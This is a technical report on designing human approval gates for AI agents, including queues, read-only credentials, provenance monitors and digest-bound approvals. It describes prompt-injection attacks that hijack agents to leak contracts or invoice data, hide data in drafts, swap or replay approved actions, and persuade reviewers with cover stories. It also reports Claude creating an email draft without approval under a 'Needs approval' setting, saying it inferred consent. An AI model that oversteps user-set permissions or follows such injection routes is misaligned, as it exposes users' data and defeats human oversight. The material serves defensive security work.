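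According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the permission mode in the programming agent Claude Code determines whether the agent asks for approval before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. If a reviewer approves a harmful command by mistake, the sandbox can still keep it from reaching other files and the network.

### Four ways to withhold power

Besides adding a gate that prompts the user, a developer can stop an agent from writing by leaving out the write tool, issuing a read-only credential, or letting the agent prepare drafts that a person sends. These four methods are easier to compare if we assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs.

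| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can still do | What would defeat the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No write tool | Read whatever its login covers, leak data through outward reads, and put falsehoods in its answer | Another tool, such as a shell, that can reach the same service |
| Read-only credential | The same | A stronger credential within the agent's reach |
| Drafts but no sending | The same, and prepare misleading drafts | A user who sends a draft without checking it |
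| Prompt at each write | The same, and request any write as often as it likes | A reviewer who approves a harmful request |

The first two look alike to the user, but the service enforces only the second. Anthropic lets the owners of a business account block the write tools of a connector (Claude's link to an outside service), and individual users cannot override the block. Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a short guide to setting up read-only connectors, that signing in to the service still creates "a connection with full permissions". Claude's software blocks writes, but the stored credential would still allow them if someone stole it or the block failed.

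A read-only credential can still give an agent too much access. Claude normally has the same access to a connected service as the person using it. Some organisations instead set up a connector with one shared credential, and Anthropic notes that such a connector can reach whatever the credential can. A hijacked agent working for a junior employee might then read files that the employee isn't allowed to open.

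An email agent can be allowed to save drafts but not send them, so that the user approves each message in a program the agent does not control. The agent saves a reply in the drafts folder, and the user opens it in their usual mail application and presses "send". A hijacked agent can still put the wrong recipient on a draft or attach the wrong file, and if it can edit existing drafts, it can alter one that the user has already checked. The agent's login must also lack permission to send mail, because otherwise only the agent's own software prevents it from sending. Convenience tends to weaken this separation. Claude's Gmail connector, for example, can now send messages, and Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* recommends having Claude ask for approval every time.

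Prompting for approval at each call preserves the most functions but gives the weakest guarantee, because a hijacked agent can word its request persuasively or place a harmful request among ordinary ones. The other arrangements don't depend on anyone noticing this, so it makes sense to use them for everything the task doesn't require and save prompts for the rest.

Some products withhold write tools for only part of a task. Open WebUI's *Approvals and plan mode* describes a mode in which the agent researches and prepares a plan without write tools, then begins the work only after the user approves the plan. This prevents early changes, but the agent has its write tools back if it reads an injection after that point, so individual writes still need approval.

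### Which actions deserve a prompt

A rule that holds every write for approval treats renaming a file the same as paying an invoice. Pausing the agent after a fixed number of steps is no better. A pause every ten steps would interrupt an agent twenty times while it tidies a folder with two hundred easily reversed changes, yet an agent could still leak a contract in one email between pauses.

Designers do better to consider how much harm each action would do if it were wrong. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists three reasons for extra review: an action can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending invitations, changing who can see a file, deleting records and making purchases.

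How easily an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Moving an email to the trash is easy to undo, but deleting it permanently may not be. *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to Anthropic's agent for office work, says that Cowork asks the user before permanently deleting any files. According to Claude Code's documentation, no rule that the user writes in advance can approve a command that removes certain critical folders. Quantity also matters, because restoring one archived message takes a few seconds, but finding several thousand wrongly archived messages could take days. A gate should therefore count the items each call affects and add up repeated calls, so that an agent cannot empty an inbox twenty messages at a time without a prompt.

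Who can see the result of a write action matters most for data theft. Under the setting that OpenAI's *Permission modes* recommends for most work with Codex, the agent can edit files in the current project and run routine commands there without asking, but it asks before it uses the internet or leaves the project folder. The agent may still overwrite the user's work, so this is not a read-only default. It is a reasonable choice for programmers who keep earlier versions of their files, because they can undo a bad edit but cannot retrieve a stolen password.

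A read can need approval when its result will reach more people. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*, when somebody in a Slack channel asks Claude to use their private accounts, Claude first asks for permission. The user can then review every result before it appears in the channel, or only those that an automated check flags as sensitive. The search changes nothing, but posting the answer could show a private document to everyone in the channel.

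For purchases, the gate needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment, because an agent could split a large sum into many small payments.

### What agents on the market do

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines five commercial agents and 21 proposals, most of them academic, for letting users control an agent's permissions. The proposals try to reduce the user's effort, to express rules in a formal language, or to enforce them with software that gives the same answer every time. Twelve have such deterministic enforcement, but none fully combines all three aims. Only three ask the user to decide while the agent is running, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

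The commercial agents relied much more on prompts. In May and June 2026, the researchers set up new accounts for Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. If an agent had configurable permissions, they connected it to a test mailbox or folder, gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each setting. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve any in advance. Codex had an automatic reviewer that was off by default and, once switched on, applied to every tool in the session.

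Claude had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the call as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The only way to rule out unapproved drafts was to block the tool.

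This case did little harm because the researchers had asked for the draft and nobody else received it. The label was still misleading, because a user who selects "Needs approval" expects to make the decision. A model that infers consent from a conversation may also infer it from planted text. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the software of any of the five agents, so they do not know how often Claude made such decisions or what else it would have approved.

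The researchers found no way to permit or forbid particular actions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a browser on one of OpenAI's machines. The agent also opened Gmail without the permission that chat mode required. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions among the product's safeguards, but OpenAI decided which actions counted as high-impact.

Both companies have since changed their products. OpenAI has withdrawn agent mode and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own cloud browser. At first this browser could not sign in to websites or make payments, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that a task would stop if it needed either. Notebookcheck reports that since 25 August users have been able to sign in through a separate form, which hides the password from the model. The browser stays signed in afterwards, so an attacker who hijacks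 the agent may be able to use the account even though they cannot learn the password.

For connected applications, OpenAI now offers settings that range from asking before every read to allowing all actions. One of the middle settings, "Allow read actions", is a read-only default. In workspace agents, which organisations build for their staff, write actions need a person's approval unless the agent's author changes this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Administrators can also choose which actions an application offers. New actions added by the application's developer do not become available automatically, although some applications lack this control, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

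Anthropic now documents the behaviour that the survey found. In Claude's Auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" runs without asking the user unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. Auto mode is becoming the default for individual subscribers and smaller organisations. Users who want to approve actions themselves must select Manual mode.

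A tool set to "Always allow" now receives less scrutiny in Auto mode than it did earlier in the year. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a 2026 training workshop for the company Grupo Salinas, contains an older version of Anthropic's table of settings, in which Claude reviewed writes and deletions by such tools. Under the current rules, these tools run without that review unless the connector marks them as destructive. Sending an email does not destroy anything, so a send tool may lack that mark and could run unchecked.

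Anthropic is also introducing an "Always ask" setting, which makes Claude ask before each use of a chosen tool in every mode. This setting would have prevented the unapproved draft. But it covers only the chosen tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool. The user also overrides the setting by choosing "Always allow" in a later prompt.

Business accounts have a stricter default. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says members must approve write tools for each task, and the software ignores any permanent permission they saved earlier, unless the organisation's owner changes the setting. Approval for a task is broader than approval for a call, because it could also cover a message that an injection adds later in the same task.

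The exemption for reads depends on the labels that developers attach to their tools. Cowork exempts a tool only if its connector labels it read-only. Most custom connectors have no labels, so all their tools need approval. This is a cautious way to handle missing labels, but it means people must approve harmless look-ups. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, uses the same label and by default runs read-only tools without approval.

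## Why does delayed approval stop an automated leak, and when does it not?

Most commercial agents use synchronous approval, which means they ask for approval while the user is present and wait for the answer. With asynchronous approval, the software stores the request and somebody decides later, outside the agent's run. The delay stops an automated leak because an attacker's planted text can steer the agent only while the agent is running. If sending the data requires a later decision by a person whom the text does not control, the run can end without the data being sent.

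Synchronous approval, given during the run, is the more common form. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of security controls for agents, covers 15 systems that use it, most of which ask for approval of each command or call.

### The two sequences

The table follows the theft of a contract from an inbox under each form of approval.

| Stage | Synchronous approval | Asynchronous approval |
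|---|---|---|
| Injection | The agent opens a stranger's message and follows its instructions | The same |
| Private read | The agent opens the contract | The same |
| Request to send | The run pauses and the user sees a prompt | The software stores the request and the agent continues |
| Before the decision | The run stays open | The agent finishes its summary and the run ends |
| Approval | The message goes out and the agent continues | A separate program sends the message |
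| Refusal | The agent receives the refusal and may try again | The software discards the request, with no agent running |
| No answer | The run stays paused or times out | The request expires |

A synchronous gate also stops an unattended agent from leaking the contract, provided the software never treats a missing answer as approval. But an agent that reaches a prompt at two in the morning does nothing more until somebody wakes up, so its owner may turn the prompts off. With asynchronous approval, the message waits in a queue while the agent finishes everything that does not depend on it. The main security benefit for unattended agents may be that people are more willing to leave the gate on.

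### What else the delay changes

A delay also gives people time to detect an attack and cancel requests. Suppose an attacker sends the same planted message to everyone in a company, and one employee reports it an hour later. The security team can search the queue for requests to the attacker's address and cancel them. With synchronous prompts, some employees would already have clicked "allow".

Delayed approval also lets the reviewer decide outside the agent's conversation. A user in the middle of a task wants it finished, and a hijacked agent can explain why the contract has to go out. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested planted messages that invented a chain of approvals, or claimed that somebody had already approved the action and the agent should resume without asking. These messages were meant to deceive the model, but a hijacked agent could repeat the same story to its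 user. A reviewer who sees only the recipient, the text and the attachment will not see that story unless the agent has written it into the message.

A hijacked agent can also ask again after a refusal. If a user catches nine harmful requests in ten and judges each one independently, an agent that tries five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the user reviews requests only after the run has ended, the agent cannot respond to a refusal. It could still submit several versions during the run, so the queue needs a limit on requests per run. A scheduled agent may also read the same planted message the next day and repeat the request, which is a reason to remove the message as well as refuse the request.

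An approval queue can group similar requests from many runs and users. Fifty requests to send attachments to the same unknown address look suspicious together, even if each would look ordinary to the user asked to approve it. The survey mentions IsolateGPT, a research system that reduces the number of prompts by bundling related actions into one decision while keeping each action visible. But grouping can hide an attack, because a reviewer who approves forty replies with one click may not notice that one of them goes to a stranger.

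The protection in an unattended run follows from the design. It is unclear whether people make better decisions with a queue, because there appears to be no published experiment that compares synchronous and asynchronous approval for AI agents. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that paused the agent for human review, but they counted an attack as intercepted once the software had blocked it or referred it to a person, and did not measure what the person would have decided. A useful experiment would randomly assign reviewers to immediate prompts or a queue, give both groups the same requests, and record harmful approvals, mistaken refusals and time lost.

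### Five conditions for the protection

The delay protects data only if every outward channel goes through the approval queue. An agent that can also fetch any web page can leak the contract during the run by putting its text into the web addresses it requests, while its request to send the same contract is still waiting for approval. The queue itself can also create a channel. If a notification displays the stored message with its remote images, the reviewer's mail application may contact the attacker's server to load them before the reviewer has made a decision.

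Data can also leave through a file that another program later acts on. In the Cline compromise, the suspected route was a shared cache, from which a nightly job would load altered components hours after the agent had finished. That delay gave no protection because a program, rather than a person, took the next step. In its FAQ on agentic workflows, GitHub advises developers not to share writable caches between untrusted and protected runs.

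The agent must also not have the credential for sending email, or it could send the contract without going through the queue. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a proposal for enforcing human approvals in automated workflows, applies the same rule to an agent that asks to merge code into a project.

A request that nobody answers has to be treated as refused. If a message goes out after 24 hours unless somebody objects, an attacker can time the attack for a holiday, and the data leaks if nobody reads the request. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes both kinds of rule. A job with a required reviewer does not start until that person approves it, while a wait timer only postpones a job, by up to 30 days. A timer alone gives people time to object, but it does not stop a theft that nobody notices.

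The stored request must not change between review and execution. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless attachment and then replace it with the contract. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that this kind of swap was possible in an early version of the system under test.

The last condition is that the reviewer must be independent. Jing cites the warning that agents can defeat a separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. If the same planted text can hijack both the agent that asks and the agent that approves, everything in the queue can leak. A human reviewer can also lose independence if the attacker both plants instructions for the agent and writes to the user, so that the user expects a request about the contract. Giving the decision to someone who has not received the attacker's messages reduces this risk, though that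 person may know less about whether the request is legitimate.

### A worked example

If all five conditions hold, the contract can leak only if a reviewer wrongly approves the request. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 planted messages and 5 per cent of them hijack the agent that reads them. The gate then receives 50 requests to send private data, and the number that go through depends on the reviewer.

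For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran 169 attacks against OpenClaw with each of five models, and between 10.7 and 29.6 per cent succeeded. For the 50 attacks that arrived by email, the rates ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. Newer models have replaced some of those tested, so a success rate of 5 per cent is plausible for an email attack but is not a measurement of current products.

If a reviewer has a probability *c* of catching each of 50 harmful requests, the average number of leaks is 50 × (1 − *c*). If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *c*^50.

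| Arrangement | Average number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 100% |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% | 43.2 | Almost 100% |
| Reviewer catches 89% | 5.5 | 99.7% |
| Nobody reviews, and requests expire | 0 | 0% |

The two catch rates come from a study of coding commands, and people may find harmful emails easier or harder to recognise. The last row shows the full effect of delayed approval on a theft that depends on running unattended. Once somebody starts approving requests, the number of leaks depends on that person's accuracy, and even a good reviewer is unlikely to stop all 50. The reviewer would have to catch 98.6 per cent of the requests to have an even chance of stopping them all, and 99.9 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance.

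It is reasonable to treat the decisions as independent if 50 users each receive one request and do not talk to one another, but not if one person reviews the requests as a group. If that person makes a single decision about all 50, with an 89 per cent chance of refusing, the average is still 5.5 leaks. The chance of any leak falls from 99.7 to 11 per cent, but in that 11 per cent of cases all 50 messages go out. With five independent decisions, each covering ten requests, the chance of at least one leak is 44 per cent. Grouping therefore makes both a complete defence and a very large theft more likely.

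Grouping reduces the average number of leaks only if it helps the reviewer recognise the attack or stop the other requests. Suppose a reviewer who catches only 13.6 per cent of malicious requests checks 50 of them one by one and cancels the rest after the first catch. About six messages would leak on average, compared with 43 if each catch stopped only one message. If approved messages also waited until the reviewer had finished the group, so that one catch could cancel them all, a leak would require 50 misses in a row. The chance of that would be about 0.07 per cent if the decisions were independent, but they would not be, because a reviewer who believes a cover story once will probably believe it again. Still, the calculation suggests that the power to cancel related requests may matter as much as the reviewer's accuracy on each one.

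### Email drafts

The simplest approval queue is an email drafts folder, where the agent may save drafts but not send them. Nylas, a company that connects applications to email and calendars, recommends this setup for agents that write replies for review. A draft can stay there indefinitely without leaking data, as long as nothing else sends it.

Nylas offers a two-step procedure for agents with permission to send, in which one tool call confirms the message and another sends it. This helps prevent accidental sends. But if the agent can make both calls, a hijacked agent can confirm and send a message in the same run, unless the application asks the user in between.

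A person who sends a draft can still leak data without realising it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reply to an attacker's message. The agent finds other private information and encodes it in the reply using non-printing characters. The recipient is the one the user expects and the visible text looks normal, so even a careful user might send it. Removing such characters before the user sees the draft would stop this version of the attack. They also note that drafts are much harder to review through a voice interface than on a desktop computer.

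### GitHub's separate write job

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on software projects, often on a schedule or in response to an event. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a request to change something passes through three separate jobs by default.

1. The agent job has read-only permissions. When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, the software records the request in a file.
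2. After the agent has finished, a detection job gives the file to a second AI agent. By default this agent runs on the same AI engine as the first, but its instructions are to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job has no write permissions either.
3. If the detection job passes the file, further jobs carry out the requests, each with only the permissions it needs.

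The agent never holds the write credential and does not learn what happens to its requests. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent receives an identifier confirming only that the software has recorded an operation. Each run also has limits, which an older version of the documentation set by default at one new issue and one comment.

By default, no person approves these requests. The software delays them but decides on them automatically, so an unattended run can still leak data. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could encode secrets in public issues, proposed code changes or comments. The software removes recognisable secrets and links to unapproved sites, and a firewall restricts the agent's other connections. However, a confidential plan summarised in ordinary words has no fixed pattern for a filter to find. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*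 (2026) acknowledges that an agent may still write something that seems legitimate but is inappropriate, while staying within the developer's limits.

Developers can require human approval by placing a job with a required reviewer before the write jobs. GitHub's own infrastructure then holds the run until the reviewer approves. The automated scan comes first, so the reviewer sees only requests that have passed it. One approval releases all the writes the run has queued, which makes this a form of grouped review. A job cannot read the protected environment's secrets before the approval. According to an older version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job that nobody approves within 30 days fails automatically.

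Some settings can weaken this protection. A developer can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one has to approve. GitHub can prevent the person who started a job from approving it, but the developer has to turn this rule on. By default, administrators can bypass the reviewers, and the current version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts all waiting jobs. A developer can also give the agent write permissions directly, and those writes do not pass through the queue.

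### Approval on another device

An agent can also request authority through a channel it does not control, such as the user's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) set out a standard way to do this, known as CIBA, in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*. They designed it for tasks such as confirming a caller's identity at a call centre or letting a shop customer authorise a payment by phone. Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* applies CIBA to AI agents that work in the background. In one example, an agent finds a flight and a hotel, and the user approves the purchase on a trusted device.

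The application, called the client, sends a request to an identity provider, the service that handles the user's login. The request identifies the user. The provider immediately returns an identifier for the request and contacts the user's device. If the user consents, the client receives an access token, a credential for the service it wants to use. The identifier stops working when it expires or once the client has exchanged it for a token.

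CIBA moves the decision out of the agent's conversation but may not add much delay. In the standard's example, the request expires after 120 seconds, so the user has to answer almost as quickly as with an ordinary prompt, although a client can ask for a longer period. A missed request still fails, so the agent cannot complete the theft while the user is asleep.

The standard also leaves the designer to decide who holds the token. If the agent can read the token, it may be able to use it to send a different email once the user approves. The token should therefore go to a separate program that carries out only the approved action. The standard includes a short message that can appear on both devices, so that the user can match the request to what they were doing. This message is too short to show a whole email and its attachment, so the user needs another way to see what they are approving.

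CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted requests. The user chooses a code, and the provider contacts the user's device only if the client supplies it. The client has to ask the user for the code every time and may not store it. This would prevent a hijacked agent from repeatedly sending requests to the user's phone, but an agent working unattended could not get the code for legitimate requests either.

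### What the delay costs

The most obvious drawback of delayed approval is waiting, which gets worse when requests arrive faster than people can review them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a related problem, where an AI system either answers a question itself or refers it to experts. In simulations with medical exam questions, no queue built up when the experts could clear each referral before the next question. When they were slower, the system had to account for the queue's length to perform well. The model assumes that the experts are always right. An approval gate has fewer options than this system, because it cannot safely let outgoing messages through just because the reviewers are busy.

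The number of approval requests depends on which actions need approval. When Zhao and colleagues tested their defence on 123 ordinary tasks, it sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person. At that rate, an organisation that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would have about 65 requests to review, which would take just over two hours at two minutes each. The researchers expect higher rates where agents handle more sensitive resources. An agent whose main job is to answer email would produce a request for almost every task. In its specification, GitHub rejects manual approval as a general solution, arguing that it creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. GitHub does recommend a human reviewer for sensitive operations.

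An attacker can also exploit the approval queue's limited capacity. A hijacked agent that submits hundreds of requests may not get any data out, but it can delay legitimate requests until they expire. Limiting the number of requests per run reduces this problem.

Requests become outdated while they wait for approval. A reply that offers a meeting at three o'clock is useless by the evening, and a price may have changed by the time somebody approves the purchase. An expiry time prevents very old requests from going through, but the agent must then redo the work. The right period depends on the action. A payment offer might need to expire within minutes, whereas a proposed correction to a document could wait for weeks.

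The reviewer may also lack context. A user prompted a few seconds after making a request usually remembers why the agent needs to send a file, but a colleague who opens the queue the next morning may not know that the user asked for it. Showing the original request and the documents behind it would help, but text planted in those documents could then reach the reviewer. *Guarded Commits* warns that when an outside system handles the approval, its log may record the decision but not the evidence the reviewer saw.

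Some tasks cannot continue without the result of an action held for approval. For example, an agent may need a supplier's answer to a question before it can place an order. GitHub lets an agent queue operations that depend on earlier ones, and skips them if the earlier operation fails. That works when the agent can specify the later steps in advance, but a task that depends on a reply needs a new run after the message has been sent.

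Asynchronous approval is a poor choice for urgent work, such as blocking a stolen account or answering a customer waiting on the line. A synchronous prompt is better if the user is present. When an agent has to act unattended, the owner can permit a narrow action in advance, such as freezing an account without sending any of its data elsewhere.

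## What must an approval request show, and what must the approval be tied to?

Reviewers can judge only what an approval request shows them, and a harmful request may look normal. Suppose a user has an agent check a batch of invoices from suppliers and tells it to share nothing but the totals with an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it. The auditor will then receive invoice rows that the user told the agent not to send.

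### Why judging one call at a time is not enough

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the call itself, while a cumulative violation is evident only when somebody relates the call to earlier steps. In the invoice case, the reviewer needs to know what the user originally asked for, which data went into the file, and where the file will go, but the request shows only the destination.

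A stricter rule about individual calls would not solve the problem. A ban on sending attachments to the auditor would also block the totals, which could be in a file with the same name and format. Asking for approval earlier would not help much either, because the agent had to read the invoices to do its job, and a request to create report.csv would have looked like part of the task.

The software could instead show the reviewer everything the agent has done, but the reviewer would then have to work out which of a dozen steps mattered.

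### Four versions of the same request

In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment on how much this information helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 approval decisions (960 in all) about email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set.

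The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the call. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of approving. It quoted the user's restriction at the top and showed the file's history beside the pending action. Just above the buttons, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the recorded steps behind this statement, but they still had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

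| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

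Adding information cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and organising the same information as a ledger cut them by a further 8.3 points. After adjustment for differences between tasks, reviewers and scenarios, the estimated reduction from organising it was 7.9 points. The 95 per cent credible interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising it may have had no effect. The evidence that the ledger saved time compared with the log is slightly firmer, with an estimated saving of about five seconds per decision and an interval of 0.1 to 11 seconds. The experiment gives good reason to show reviewers the history, but only weak evidence for organising it as a ledger.

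Reviewers using the ledger took about twice as long as those with the conventional prompt. They also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 compared with 10. These drawbacks matter more in ordinary use, where most requests are legitimate. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment. Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests, but reviewers would refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and take four to five hours longer. That could be worthwhile for messages that might carry medical records out of a hospital, but probably not for calendar entries. The volunteers also took part in only a short session in which half the requests were harmful, and approval fatigue could reduce the benefit over months of use.

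The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. The sample is small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file whose contents passed through several other files, and they suggest showing each step.

### Tracing where a file came from

The statement on the screen is useful only if it is correct, and in the experiment it always was. In a working system, a monitor would have to produce it. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records the tool calls the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also keeps a record of each file's ancestry. When the agent writes a new file from *k* inputs, the file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

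L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input *k*)

Here L(*x*) is the set of sources from which *x* may derive, and the formula means that the new file's set includes every source in its inputs' sets. The monitor does not check whether the agent actually copied anything from a given input, so it may list a source that contributed nothing, but it should not omit a sensitive one.

Knowing that a file derives from the private rows is not enough to decide the invoice case, because the permitted totals derive from them too. The monitor therefore checks whether the way the agent derived the file complies with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

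Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 actions that broke a restriction. It flagged 107 of them (89.2 per cent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, it found only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations, which suggests that a gate that judges each call separately would miss many of them. The actions were scripted variants of 24 scenarios, so they were less varied than the same number of unrelated actions would be.

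The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They planted instructions in 120 runs of an agent using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With every request approved, the agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs (43.3 per cent). When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, the number fell to 6 (5.0 per cent). The agent had proposed a forbidden action in only 58 of the runs, so about one such proposal in ten still succeeded. Blocking also reduced completed legitimate tasks from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results.

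The monitor uses no language model and added a median of 24 milliseconds to each check, so it would need little computing power. Its main weakness is that it needs a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it found only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7 per cent. Records will often have such gaps when an agent uses other companies' tools. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer's time than asking about every action, provided that the monitor can detect when its record is incomplete. Other systems label the data and enforce written rules about where data with each label may go.

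### Who should write the request

Attackers try to make harmful requests look routine, and an agent they control can help if it writes the request the reviewer reads. Even an accurate history then helps little, because the reviewer may be approving a description that doesn't match the pending call.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. In the paper's design, a gateway on a separate computer holds the pending call and generates the approval request from it. The user sees the real recipients and arguments on a phone. The agent can add an explanation, but it appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

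Kodathala and colleagues tested the design with language models and simulated reviewers, not people. When 15 language models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30 per cent of harmful requests. When they saw the gateway's version, they refused 98 per cent. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests, up from none with the description alone, but in 88 of those 103 mistaken refusals the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Without those 88, the rate would have been 2 per cent. The improvement shows how much the agent's descriptions had left out, but not how many people would notice the same details.

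Showing the agent's explanation may be harmful even in a box marked as untrusted. The researchers programmed one simulated reviewer to believe the agent's text whenever it was visible. Against this reviewer, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded, whether the agent or the gateway generated the request. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5 per cent. The explanation hardly affected the 15 language models, and people may fall anywhere between those models and the simulated reviewer. A reviewer who opens a request the next morning needs some context, and quoting the user's own instructions, as the ledger does, is safer than relying on the agent's reasons.

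### Tying the approval to the action

A correct display does not help if a different action can run after the reviewer approves. The remedy is to bind the approval to the action the reviewer saw. For an email to the auditor, this takes four steps.

1. Fix the action. The gate stores the complete call in a standard form, including every recipient, the text and the attachment. It then calculates a digest, a short string that in practice changes if any part of the call changes. The digest has to cover the contents of report.csv as well as its name, because otherwise the file could change after the review.
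2. Display the stored action. The component that holds the call generates the request for the reviewer, so the display and the digest describe the same email.
3. Issue the approval. The approval contains the digest, an identifier and an expiry time, and it is valid for one use.
4. Compare again at execution. Just before sending the email, the gate recalculates the digest and checks that the approval has not expired or been used. It marks the approval as used and then sends the email.

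If *c* is the call that the reviewer saw, *c′* is the call about to run, and *H* is the function that calculates the digest, then the call may run at time *t* only if

*H*(*c′*) = *H*(*c*), *t* < expiry time, and number of previous uses = 0.

In the last step, the gate marks the approval as used before it sends the email, because otherwise a crash between the two operations could let the same approval send the email twice. With this order, a crash could leave an approved email unsent and the user would have to approve it again, which is safer because nobody can undo a sent email.

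*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) follows the same order, with an expiring permission that the system uses up before the action starts. The design also checks separately who was entitled to choose each argument. For example, an error log may supply the path of a file that needs repair, but text in the log cannot determine which tool the agent uses or mark the repair as approved. All the permissions for an action must refer to the same record of it, so that the agent cannot combine permissions granted for different actions. In 400 test runs with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro saw no unauthorised action get past these checks, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely.

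### What happens when a step is missing

Jing shows how easily a developer can leave out part of this procedure, even when building a system for the purpose. The system has separate components to propose, approve, carry out and audit actions, but its first version checked only the agent's stated intent, not the file about to run. When Jing tried seven ways of changing an action after approval, two of them deleted a decoy file. After the repair, none did. The system blocked 90.3 per cent of attempted changes when it checked the exact bytes before execution, up from 61.3 per cent without that check.

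The third version still allowed an approval to be used more than once. It blocked 77.8 per cent of attempts to replay an old approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100 per cent. The reuse was hard to see in the results because each reused approval produced an ordinary-looking verdict. Jing found both faults by running the attacks and checking what they did, and nobody had noticed either by reviewing the design.

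Enforcing single use also requires a reliable record of used approvals, because a missing entry could make a used approval look unused. Jing's log lost 9.66 per cent of entries when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. Jing prevented the losses by making the programs take turns, but each write then took about four and a half times as long.

These repairs made approvals apply to the right action, but could not improve the decisions to approve. In separate tests, Jing disguised dangerous commands to get them past the gate's rules. The attacks succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time, with or without the check on the exact bytes, because the gate had approved the harmful command itself. Adding a sandbox reduced the rate to 7.7 per cent.

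Common tools for building agents often don't bind an approval to the exact action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages that run agents and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three blocked every attempt to change the action after approval, one blocked some attempts, and four let a different action run. Five mechanisms that normally accept an approval only once would accept it again if the software restored an earlier state of the run. Developers can add their own checks, but they should not assume that a package's approval function includes them.

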